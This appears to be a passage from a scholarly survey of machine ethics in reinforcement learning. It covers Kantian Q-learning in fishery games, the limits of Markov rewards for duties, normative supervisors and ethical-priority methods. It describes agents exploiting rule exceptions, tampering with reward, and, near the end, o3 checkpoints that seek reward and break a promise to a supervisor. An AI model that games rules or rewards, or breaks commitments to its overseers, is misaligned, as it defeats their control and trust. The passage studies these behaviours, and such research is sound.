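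The second test adapts GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) designed for language models in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishery version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to that limit. When the lake is full, each agent can sustainably take 10 tons a month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it cannot recover. Across this and two similar scenarios, the best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for a full year in 53% of runs, and most of the others never did.

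Prompting the agents to universalise significantly lengthened survival. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the added instruction gave them a specific amount and told them that if everyone took more than that, the stock would shrink the next month. Piatti and colleagues trace most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions, so the prompt may have helped mainly by giving them a limit they couldn't work out themselves. A prompt that gave the same figure without mentioning what would happen if everyone exceeded it would help to show how much universalising itself contributed.

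Bharadwaj and colleagues rebuilt the fishery for tabular Q-learning agents. The lake holds 20 tons per agent. Each agent requests one of eight amounts between 0 and 50 tons, and its reward is its own catch. After a million training steps, the agents fished for a year, starting with a full lake. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of their catches.

| Method | 5 agents: months survived | 5 agents: tons each | 5 agents: equality | 200 agents: months survived | 200 agents: tons each | 200 agents: equality |
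|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 1.00 | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 1 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Average reward, 10% random actions | 12 | 113 | 0.70 | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |
| Average reward, 50% random actions | 12 | 2 | 0.84 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |
| Friend-Q | 1 | 20 | 0.90 | not run | not run | not run |

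The successful version matched the exact solution at every group size. Five agents trained on the average reward came close to the exact solution's total catch but divided it unequally, because their reward depended only on the group's total.

Kant-Q failed when the agents explored independently, because they hardly ever chose the same action. With eight possible catches and half of all actions random, five agents match on an action that none of them currently favours about once in a million attempts. Shared exploration avoids this by giving every agent the same random seed, so that they all take the same random action at every step of training. They act on what they have learned only after training ends. The training time needed then grows very slowly with the number of agents.

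But the shared seed makes the match bit redundant. If all agents always act alike, every round is a match, and an ordinary Q-learner with the same seed would make the same corrections. The baselines in the table lacked this seed. The fishery results therefore show that agents learn to share a resource if they only experience what happens when everyone does the same thing. They are weaker evidence for the rule of ignoring mismatches, though that rule did succeed without a shared seed in the two-player game.

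### When players need to act differently

Suppose two agents each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both flip a coin, they differ half the time and average 1/2, the best they can do with a shared rule for randomising. A Kant-Q agent would be rewarded only when the actions differ, and it ignores those rounds, so both its entries would tend to 0.

Hofstadter described a larger version. Twenty people are each told that they will win a billion dollars if they are the only one to reply. Superrational players would each reply with probability 1/20. Someone then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is just under 2%. This is better than nothing but much worse than a rule that picks one player to reply.

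A rule can be universal even if it tells people to do different things. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis discusses two people whose telephone call is cut off. If both call back, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, nothing happens. Each can want everyone to follow the rule "Whoever made the call should call back". Kant-Q cannot represent this rule, because its table covers only actions that everyone takes at once. It cannot represent tit-for-tat either, because tit-for-tat prescribes different actions to the two agents after one has exploited the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues regard universalising policies instead of actions as the main open problem.

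Roemer can deal with some unequal positions by imagining the players before chance has assigned them. In his version of the dictator game, a coin toss decides which of two players will divide a dollar. Each player asks what division they would want the winner to make, whoever wins. Players who are averse to risk would choose an equal split, while a player indifferent to risk would accept any division. Similar reasoning could give me a reason to help a neighbour who is now too ill to help me, since either of us might have fallen ill. But it requires me to imagine a position I do not occupy, and a Kant-Q agent learns only from its own position.

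### Partners who don't universalise

A Kant-Q agent that has trained with others like it cannot learn to protect itself against a defector. Suppose its entries in the standard game have reached 30 for cooperating and 29 for defecting, and it now meets an agent that always defects. Their actions match only when the Kant-Q agent defects at random. Such a round is worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, so the entry for defecting does not change. The entry for cooperating stays at 30 because the two agents never cooperate together. However long it continues to learn, the Kant-Q agent will go on cooperating for a payoff of 1. In a larger group, a single constant defector prevents everyone from learning about cooperation, since no cooperative round ever counts as a match.

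Language-model agents can at least object when another agent takes too much. Piatti and colleagues took groups of four GPT-4o agents, without the universalisation prompt, and added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became less equal, but in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Sloev and Lianos (2026) found a way to protect a Kantian without retaliation in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*. They use a version of Roemer's equilibrium in which each player asks whether it would want everyone's contribution to a public good multiplied by the same factor. In a simple example, each unit contributed is worth 1 to both players, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. A selfish player contributes 1 whatever the other does, so two selfish players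 get 1.5 each. Two Kantians can contribute 2 each and get 2 each. When a Kantian meets a selfish player, the Kantian contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, and the selfish player gets 2.12.

If the Kantian counts only contributions above the selfish level, the selfish player's contribution counts as 0, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it unchanged. Since only the Kantian's own contribution can change, its best choice is also 1, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still reach 2 each.

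Whether others can exploit the agent depends on where zero is set, as it does for altruism on a logarithmic scale. Setting zero at the selfish level is less arbitrary than most choices, but the Kantian has to know what that level is. The resulting player also looks a lot like a conditional cooperator, which does more than self-interest requires only when its partner does too.

### Payoffs and maxims

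Kant's own test applies to maxims, which include the agent's reason for acting. In the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account, a maxim also includes how the agent understands the action. *Kantian Free Riding* (Wieland, 2024) sets out Christine Korsgaard's influential reading of the test. The agent takes a maxim of the form "to achieve this purpose, I will do that", imagines that everyone with that purpose acts this way, and asks whether the action would still achieve it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, because if everyone in need of money made such promises, nobody would believe them.

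Kant also rejected some maxims that would still achieve their purpose if everyone followed them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that a world where nobody helps anyone is conceivable, but that no one can consistently will it, since we all sometimes need help. In both cases Kant is looking for a contradiction, in thought or in the will, not merely a lower payoff.

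A Kantian equilibrium involves no such contradiction. If universal deceit brought every player a payoff of 3.1 and universal honesty brought 3, the equilibrium would be deceit. Like a binding contract, the equilibrium also leaves out anyone who is not a player, such as the customers of two sellers who keep prices high together. Nor does it take account of players' reasons. If one fisher took 10 tons to spare the lake and another took 10 tons to keep the price of fish up, Kant-Q would treat them as identical. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) accepts that his theory selects actions, whereas Kant's imperative concerns maxims. He also admits that he was ambiguous about whether Kantian optimisation is meant to be rational or moral.

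Bringing in reasons does not remove every difficulty. Korsgaard's test seems to forbid playing tennis on Sunday morning to avoid the crowds, an innocent plan that would fail if everybody did the same. The game in which agents have to act differently has the same structure. Wieland answers that the tennis player, unlike a free rider, lets their plans depend on what other people prefer. A maxim can include that condition, but Kant-Q agents do not observe other people's preferences, and their tables have no place to record them.

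The formal version does preserve the refusal to make an exception of oneself. Wieland imagines a thousand fishers who have agreed to clean a polluted lake. Each could reason that one person's work will not decide whether the fish survive, so it is better to stay at home whatever the others do. Wieland faults this reasoning because the fisher relies on others to do what the fisher will not. A Kant-Q agent cannot plan this way because it has no estimate of what it would gain by being the only one to defect.

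Kant-Q is closer to Kant in one respect than the fine Tennant and colleagues imposed for defecting against a cooperator, because a large enough temptation can outweigh a fine. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator in the standard game rose from 4 to 400, Kant-Q agents would still learn the values 30 and 29.

That seems to be the best case for the name, but the designer left the exception out of the agent's table, so the agent never considers the temptation, let alone refuses it. The protection also depends on the ban on randomising. With 400 at stake, players who could randomise would want everyone to defect about half the time, each hoping to be the only defector.

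## Obligation and the limits of what reward can express

Kant-Q builds its moral constraint into the agent's table. Most designers instead try to get moral conduct from the reward, and many of their rewards fail to capture the moral idea behind them. A better formula would help in some cases, but in others no formula can, because the usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state and action.

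### Treating two people alike

Suppose an agent meets Ana and Ben in turn, forever. Each time, it can help or refuse, and nothing it does affects whom it meets next. Its only duty is to treat them alike, so it may help both or refuse both.

There are four possible policies: help both, refuse both, help only Ana, and help only Ben. If the agent starts with Ana and does x to Ana and y to Ben, the first two rounds bring it

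r(Ana, x) + γ r(Ben, y)

and each later pair of rounds brings the same again, further discounted. The total is this amount divided by 1 − γ². Adding the totals for "help both" and "refuse both" uses each of the four possible rewards exactly once. So does adding the totals for the two policies that favour someone. Therefore

V(help both) + V(refuse both) = V(help only Ana) + V(help only Ben)

Suppose a reward makes both even-handed policies optimal, each with the highest possible total, V*. By the equation, the other two totals must also add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, so both equal V*, and favouring Ana and favouring Ben are optimal too. A reward also cannot meet the weaker requirement that each even-handed policy have a higher total than either of the others, because the left side of the equation would then be larger than the right.

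With γ = 0.9, for example, a designer might set rewards of 0.9 for helping Ana, −1 for helping Ben and 0 for refusing either. Over each pair of rounds, helping both and refusing both each give a discounted total of 0, but helping only Ana gives 0.9, so the agent learns to favour her.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the reverse of this example, in which the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. The paper considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events, and proves that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

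Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

A designer could secure equal treatment by rewarding every act of help, but this goes beyond what the duty requires. For example, a teacher who must be fair about deadlines may accept late work from everyone or from no one.

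### The price of memory

The proof assumes that the state contains only the person the agent is meeting. If the state also records the agent's last action, the designer can give a reward of 1 for repeating it and 0 for changing it. With γ = 0.9, always helping and always refusing both receive a total of 9, and an agent that helps only one person receives nothing. The penalty that Tennant and colleagues imposed for defecting against a recent cooperator already relies on this kind of memory.

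Remembering more rounds quickly makes learning harder. With two actions, there are 1,024 possible records of the last ten rounds and over a million of the last twenty, and a learner that uses a table has to visit each of them many times. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

The designer also has to know in advance what the agent will need to remember. For this version of equal treatment, the agent only needs to remember one action, but a promise requires a record of what it promised and to whom. A poor choice of memory can create new faults. If an agent that always helps refuses Ben once by accident, it will earn 1 for refusing Ana next and 0 for helping her, so it will refuse from then on.

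### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This is the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute it, but work out what has to be true of someone's preferences for it to hold. The preferences are between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They must satisfy five axioms:

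| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
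| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on the event |

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four axioms in the 1940s to show that a rational agent's preferences can take the form of expected utility. Given those four, a designer can always define the reward for an event as the amount the event adds to the utility of the history so far, though that reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom makes a Markov reward possible.

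Under the fifth axiom, an earlier event can weaken or erase a later preference but cannot reverse it. The duty to treat people alike requires a reversal, because an agent should help Ben if it helped Ana and refuse him if it refused her. Bowling and colleagues trace Abel's example to this axiom and note that a richer state resolves the problem. Much of ordinary morality also depends on what someone did earlier, including the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return favours that W. D. Ross listed in *The Right and the Good* (1930).

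Abel and colleagues also describe a problem that extra memory does not solve. Two policies may differ only in a state the agent never reaches, like two clerks who never handle cash, one of whom would steal it if given the chance. No reward can rank one policy above the other, because both lead to the same events. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assuming that goals concern only what happens. This is reasonable for engineering, but an Aristotelian would object that the clerk who would steal is already dishonest.

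### Values that resist comparison

Completeness fails if two values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang. They also point out that having no preference differs from being indifferent.

Philosophers often test whether someone considers two options equally good by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a judge finds neither the just sentence nor the merciful one better, and the merciful one then becomes slightly more attractive because it would save the court an hour's work. If the judge had considered the two equally good, the merciful one should now seem better. If neither does, the judge did not consider them equal. No reward can represent this judgement, because it would have to give the original two options the same number,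 and any improvement to one would then break the tie.

A designer could give the agent several rewards and let it reject an option only if another does better on all of them. Such an agent might swap the improved merciful option for the just one, then the just one for the original merciful one. Neither swap would give it an option it considered worse than the one it held, but it would end up with a worse option than it started with. To avoid this, it has to remember which options it has already given up.

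An agent with incomplete preferences still has to act. A program will somehow choose between options it cannot rank, but its choice is not evidence that the chosen value matters more.

### Absolute priorities

Continuity conflicts with the idea that some considerations always come first. Suppose a delivery robot can arrive early, arrive late, or kill a pedestrian. Continuity implies that some chance of death is so small that risking it for an early arrival is exactly as good as certainly arriving late. If the rewards are 10 for arriving early, 9 for arriving late and −1,000,000 for killing someone, the robot will take the risk whenever the chance of death is below 1 in 1,000,010. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

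The axiom is less shocking than it sounds, since everyone who drives to work accepts a small chance of killing someone. An absolutist can reply that the prohibition covers intentional killing, not every risk of death, but must then say how much risk is too much. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that a simple limit on risk creates a problem, because two actions can each fall within the limit and together exceed it.

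Limits on risk can also violate independence. Suppose a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible while keeping the risk of serious injury to 1% or less. Surgery cures more people than drugs, but it injures 2% of them, while the drugs injure none, so the limit rules out surgery. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets any treatment. The risk from a policy of surgery falls to 1%, so the hospital should now choose surgery over drugs, though neither treatment has changed. In this case, it seems wiser to follow the axiom than the limit. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity.

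### The fair lottery

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond described a case that is harder to reconcile with independence. In one version, Ana and Ben both need a kidney and have equal claims to the only one available, so giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben are equally good. Mixing each option, half and half, with giving it to Ana leaves the first option unchanged and turns the second into a fair coin toss. Independence implies that the two are still equally good, so tossing the coin is no better than giving Ana the kidney. To many people the coin toss seems clearly better, because it gives Ben a chance.

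A defender of the axiom can say that the outcomes are different. Ana getting the kidney after a fair toss is one history, and Ana getting it because the agent picked her is another, so the first can earn 1.2 and the second 1. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome defended this kind of redescription when it is rational to care about the difference. Without a restriction like this, people could rescue the axiom from any counterexample by describing the outcomes more finely, and the axiom would no longer rule anything out.

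Redescription also leaves the designer to make the reward depend on past events. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, because she thinks this is better than simply giving it to one of them. The loser asks for another toss for the same reason. The mother can answer that the child has already had a chance, but a reward that doesn't depend on earlier tosses cannot take that into account. If every toss earned 0.2 and giving away the treat earned 1, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would get 1.1 from tossing once and then giving the treat away, but 2 from tossing forever.

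### Priorities, caution and freedom

Diamond was arguing against a theorem by John Harsanyi, who had used axioms like these to argue that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a counterpart for reinforcement learning. When an agent has several rewards to consider, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards.

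Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward cannot be used to put one objective strictly before another, judge a policy by its worst result, or count how many objectives reach a minimum. These correspond roughly to the absolute priority of duty, Rawls's concern for the worst off, and the view that everyone should have enough. A single Markov reward also cannot express proportional fairness, yet the agents that Xu and colleagues trained learned to pursue it. Skalse and Abate suggest that this is possible because a learning algorithm can work directly with any smooth function of the separate rewards' expected totals. Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes pursue objectives that no single Markov reward can express.

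Skalse and Abate's second class of tasks involves caution about risk. A cautious agent might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Doctors arguably owe this kind of caution to their patients. Economists model it by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can do the same for every course of events. A designer can get around the theorem in some environments, or by recording the reward so far in the state.

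The third class, which they call modal, depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. In any single environment, a designer can express this by working out which states allow a return and penalising the rest. But no single ordinary reward expresses it in every environment, unless the instruction makes no real difference.

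On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could. A penalty for interfering would never apply to that master. So to train an agent to leave people free in Pettit's sense, the designer would have to identify every state in which the agent has power over someone.

These theorems require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. If the reward only has to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, some Markov reward always works. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so it matters which imperfect one they learn instead.

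### After a duty has been broken

Ethics also needs to rank imperfect options, because people do not always do what they should. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises because someone has broken another one. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are hard to express in formal logic.

Suppose someone has promised to help a neighbour move house. They can help, stay away and phone to apologise, or stay away and say nothing. They ought to help, but if they don't, they ought at least to phone. A flat penalty of 1 for staying away is the same for the last two options, so an agent that stays away will not phone if phoning takes any effort. Penalties of 0, 1 and 2 would rank the three options correctly, so a Markov reward can express a simple contrary-to-duty obligation.

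If the apology comes later, the state has to record the broken promise, and the designer must be careful about how to reward the apology. Suppose breaking the promise carries a penalty of 1 and apologising a round later brings a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 0.8 by breaking promises to apologise for them. It is safer to subtract 0.2 for each later round without an apology. Never apologising then adds 1.8 to the original penalty, while an apology that takes 0.5 of effort in the next round adds only 0.45. An agent that breaks its promise will therefore apologise, but it will still break the promise for any gain above 1.45, and the neighbour may feel that such a commitment was never much of a promise.

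### Adding logic to a learner

Real systems of rules contain many duties, exceptions and definitions, which makes it hard to assign all the penalties by hand. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses a program called a "normative supervisor" to work out when a penalty is due. At each step, the supervisor translates the situation and the rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If a theorem prover can derive that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent gets a penalty. The logic handles exceptions, such as being allowed to turn right at a red light when it is safe, and definitions, such as what counts as safe.

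Neufeld tested this in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. Eating the ghost when it turned blue earned 200 points, but Pac-Man had a duty to be benevolent. The rules stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The supervisor could also block forbidden actions while the game was running. Over 1,000 test games, the results were:

| Training | Supervisor blocks actions during tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
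|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game reward and penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game reward and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone reduced ghost-eating by about five sixths. Blocking actions prevented it, but made an agent that had never learned to plan around the rule play very badly. An agent with both penalties and blocking played best. When Neufeld added explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, trained agents again ate as many ghosts as the ordinary learner.

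But the supervisor does not handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In the promise example, the rules would be "help" and "if you do not help, phone". The agent can take only one action at a time, so the theorem prover derives from the duty to help that phoning and staying silent are both forbidden. That conclusion overrides the second rule, and both actions get the same penalty. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the system of rules an action violates.

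Exceptions cause another problem, because an agent can escape a rule by arranging for an exception to apply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. If a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, it can learn to wait at a stop until it is late, picking up extra passengers, and then speed. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside.

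His remedy is to track who caused the exception. An agent is responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. Its first priority is to avoid outright violations, and its second is to avoid taking advantage of exceptions it is responsible for. In the versions that track goals, it next tries to reach them, including legitimate goals that happen to trigger an exception. It then considers other departures from the rules, and finally its ordinary reward. The agent has to remember its responsibility, and Skalse and Abate proved that no single Markov reward can reproduce this kind of strict ordering.

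A designer can also keep the duty out of the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) expresses the task as a reward and the duty as a logical formula, such as having at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. Its algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and changes one action at a time, considering only changes that still satisfy it. The algorithm can therefore get stuck on a mediocre policy. In the hazard example, even with the best amount of random exploration, it found the best permitted policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

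### Putting ethics before the task

Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a popular method in 2021 for putting ethics first while still using a weighted sum. They give the agent an ethical reward and a task reward. A policy is ethical if it gets the highest possible ethical reward, and "ethical-optimal" if it also does best at the task among ethical policies. They proved that if an ethical policy exists, some weight w makes every policy that maximises

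task reward + w × ethical reward

ethical-optimal. This may seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, but the weight only has to put the right policy on top. Consider three policies and a weight of 20:

| Policy | Ethical reward | Task reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every duty | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Breaks one duty | −1 | 14 | −6 |
| Breaks it slightly more often | −1.1 | 30 | 8 |

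The best policy correctly ranks first, but the ethically worst policy ranks second, so a learner that fails to find the best may well settle on the worst. A weight above 160 would correct this particular pair. But if policies can randomise, there are always pairs that differ less ethically, and no weight ranks all of them correctly.

An agent can also keep two Q-tables, one for ethics and one for the task, instead of combining the ethical penalty with the task reward. In each state, it considers only the actions with the highest ethical value and picks the one among them with the highest task value. The size of the penalty then makes no difference. In Neufeld's Pac-Man game, the two methods learned the same policy.

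*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* compares Rodriguez-Soto's method with its own reason-based agent, which follows a strict ranking of duties. Both agents deliver packages across a narrow bridge. People may block the way, in which case the agent can push them off, or they may fall into the water and need rescuing. Rodriguez-Soto's method had to give ethics a weight of at least 0.53 when it considered only situations reachable from the starting position. The weight rose to 3.56 when it considered all possible situations, because an agent about to complete its delivery has to turn back for a drowning person.

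Both agents rescued someone in every test episode where rescue was needed. But in 1,000 episodes, the reason-based agent pushed 44 people off the bridge, one in each episode where its two duties conflicted. Because it put rescue first, it did not wait for the person on the bridge to move. The weighted-sum agent pushed nobody, because it had learned that it could wait one step and still reach the drowning person in time. It also learned where someone would fall in and waited there.

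The reason-based agent ranked one duty above the other but took no account of probabilities. In a test where every episode began with the two duties in conflict, it had a 50% chance of pushing someone off the bridge if they collided. When the chance of drowning was 10% per step, it saved 761 people in 1,000 episodes and pushed 456. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it saved only 413 and pushed 450, but its priorities stayed the same. Its advantage is that anyone can read those priorities and correct them.

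Both agents also gave ethics too much priority over their task. In one test, a person was in the water but in no danger of drowning. Each agent took the shortest route to them, though a slightly longer one would have let it deliver its package on the way. Under a strict ranking, the task affects the choice of action only when two actions are exactly tied on ethics.

### Rewriting any theory as maximisation

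Some philosophers would say that results like these only show that designers rewarded the wrong outcomes. They argue that any moral theory can be "consequentialised", or rewritten as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, if the description of an outcome can include the action and who performed it.

A designer can encode a moral theory in reinforcement learning by giving a reward of 1 for every action the theory permits and 0 for every action it forbids. An agent that always acts permissibly gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This reward is Markov if an action's permissibility depends only on the current state. If permissibility also depends on the past, as with promises and equal treatment, the designer has to add the relevant past to the state. With unlimited memory, a reward can match the verdicts of any theory that bases permissibility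 on what has happened and always permits at least one action. It gives no guidance in a true moral dilemma, where every option is wrong and so gets 0.

However, the rewriting relies heavily on the theory it is supposed to replace. Suppose a designer penalizes an agent by 1 for every lie, and lying now would save the agent from having to lie in each of the next two rounds. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 1 for lying now and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for telling the truth, so the agent lies. Many deontologists think it is wrong to lie even to prevent more lies of one's own. The designer can get this verdict by removing the penalty where lying is unavoidable. But the penalties then reflect what the theory permits rather than how bad each lie is, and the designer had to consult the theory to set them.

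Makarova and Abbas encounter the same circularity. In their logic, an agent ought to do whatever follows from its best action, meaning the one with the highest utility. They have the obligations but not the utility from which those obligations should follow. If no step-by-step reward can supply that utility, someone has to say which histories deserve a high utility, which requires stating what the agent ought to do. They observe that this seems to make the utility unnecessary.

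### Is reinforcement learning utilitarian?

*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning commits an agent to hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. Roff argues that both use a non-moral signal, reward or pleasure, to indicate what is good, and that in both the agent chooses the action it expects to produce the most of that signal. Both therefore have similar problems. For example, an agent that tampers with its own reward signal resembles someone who enters Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides pleasant experiences in place of a real life.

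Roff also considers giving the agent several objectives, but objects that there is no principled way to choose between them. The bridge experiment partly answers this, because its algorithm calculated the weight (3.56) needed for duty to take priority in every situation. The idea that duty should take priority was still an assumption that did not come from maximisation.

Reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism more in its mathematics than in its moral content. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, whereas a selfish Q-learner counts only its own reward, which makes it closer to an egoist. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each permitted action need not count anyone's welfare. But the formalism adds up rewards much as utilitarianism adds up welfare, so a gain in one round can make up for a wrong in another unless the designer prevents it. Deontologists have reason to worry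 about this, even if they write the rewards themselves.

A reward can match an ethical theory's verdict in every case and still leave out the theory's reasons. A rule utilitarian may forbid lying because a general ban does the most good, while a Kantian forbids it because the liar could not will that everyone lie. In an environment where they agree on every case, the same reward fits both theories. If circumstances change and the ban starts to do more harm than good, only the utilitarian will want to revise it, but the reward does not show which theory it was based on.

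Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, even when the states and actions are the same. A designer who moves an agent to a new environment may therefore need a new reward, and would have to go back to the moral theory to write it. This counts against a reply that a consequentialiser might make, that a theory is nothing more than its verdicts in every possible case and a complete enough reward would include them all.

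## Moral motive and the cost of acting well

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who would not notice being cheated, because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant denies that the act has moral worth, the credit an act earns for being done for the right reason. Critics can make the same complaint about an agent trained on a moral reward, even if it always does the right thing.

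### The argument from motive

The complaint has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. An agent trained on reward acts for the sake of reward.
3. So its good acts have no moral worth.

It also assumes that earning reward is not what makes an act right, which seems a safe assumption. Rescuing someone from drowning is right because they would otherwise die, whatever reward a designer assigns to it.

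The first premise is widely held, though philosophers disagree about how much it demands. Kant required the agent to act from duty. Nomy Arpaly asks for less in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Arpaly gives Huck credit because he responds to Jim's personhood, which is what makes helping him right. On her view, an agent must respond to the right features of the situation but needs no moral theory to do so.

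In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying "gets things right", while someone who donates to look good does not. They make a related criticism of an agent that David Abel and two colleagues designed in 2016. The agent is unsure whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Its best policy is to ask a companion and then do whichever earns the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik call the policy's morality incidental because the agent chooses it for its expected reward.

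John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does right even if they hope to be paid. This is consistent with the first premise, since Mill was judging the act and agreed that motive affects our opinion of the person. The second premise is much easier to attack.

### Two senses of reward

"Acting for reward" can mean that reward shaped the agent's policy during training, or that the agent is now trying to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the first does not imply the second. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded.

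Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the press does not strengthen thoughts about it. The robot may later work out what the button does and still have no interest in pressing it.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If a robot gets reward only for binning rubbish, training favours robots that want clean floors as much as robots that want reward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Similarly, a child may learn to share because adults praise sharing, and grow up to share for a friend's sake.

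Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Q-learners are a harder case, because under the usual guarantees they will find the policy with the most reward if they try every action in every state often enough. Turner thinks no real-world agent could explore so thoroughly, but an agent in a matrix game with two actions easily can.

Even so, a Q-learner's pursuit of reward depends on whether it is still learning. For example, an agent might receive a bonus of 5 for cooperating, with γ = 0.9 and a partner that always cooperates. Once it has learned, its entries after mutual cooperation are 50 for cooperating and 45 for defecting. If the designer stops the learning and removes the bonus, the agent will cooperate forever without reward. If the learning continues at a rate of 0.1 after the bonus is removed, the entry for cooperating shrinks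 by 1% each round. After 11 rounds it drops below 45, and the agent defects.

But rejecting the second premise does not show that the agent has a good motive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. An agent trained on a moral reward may likewise learn something that merely coincided with good conduct during training. The language models that Tennant and colleagues trained to cooperate, for example, may partly have learned to write "action1".

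### Models that care what the grader wants

Turner did not analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already learned a great deal about rewards and tests from its training text, so it can reason about them, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the two are reversed. This contrast matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that its developers want the same thing.

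In the main honesty test, each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

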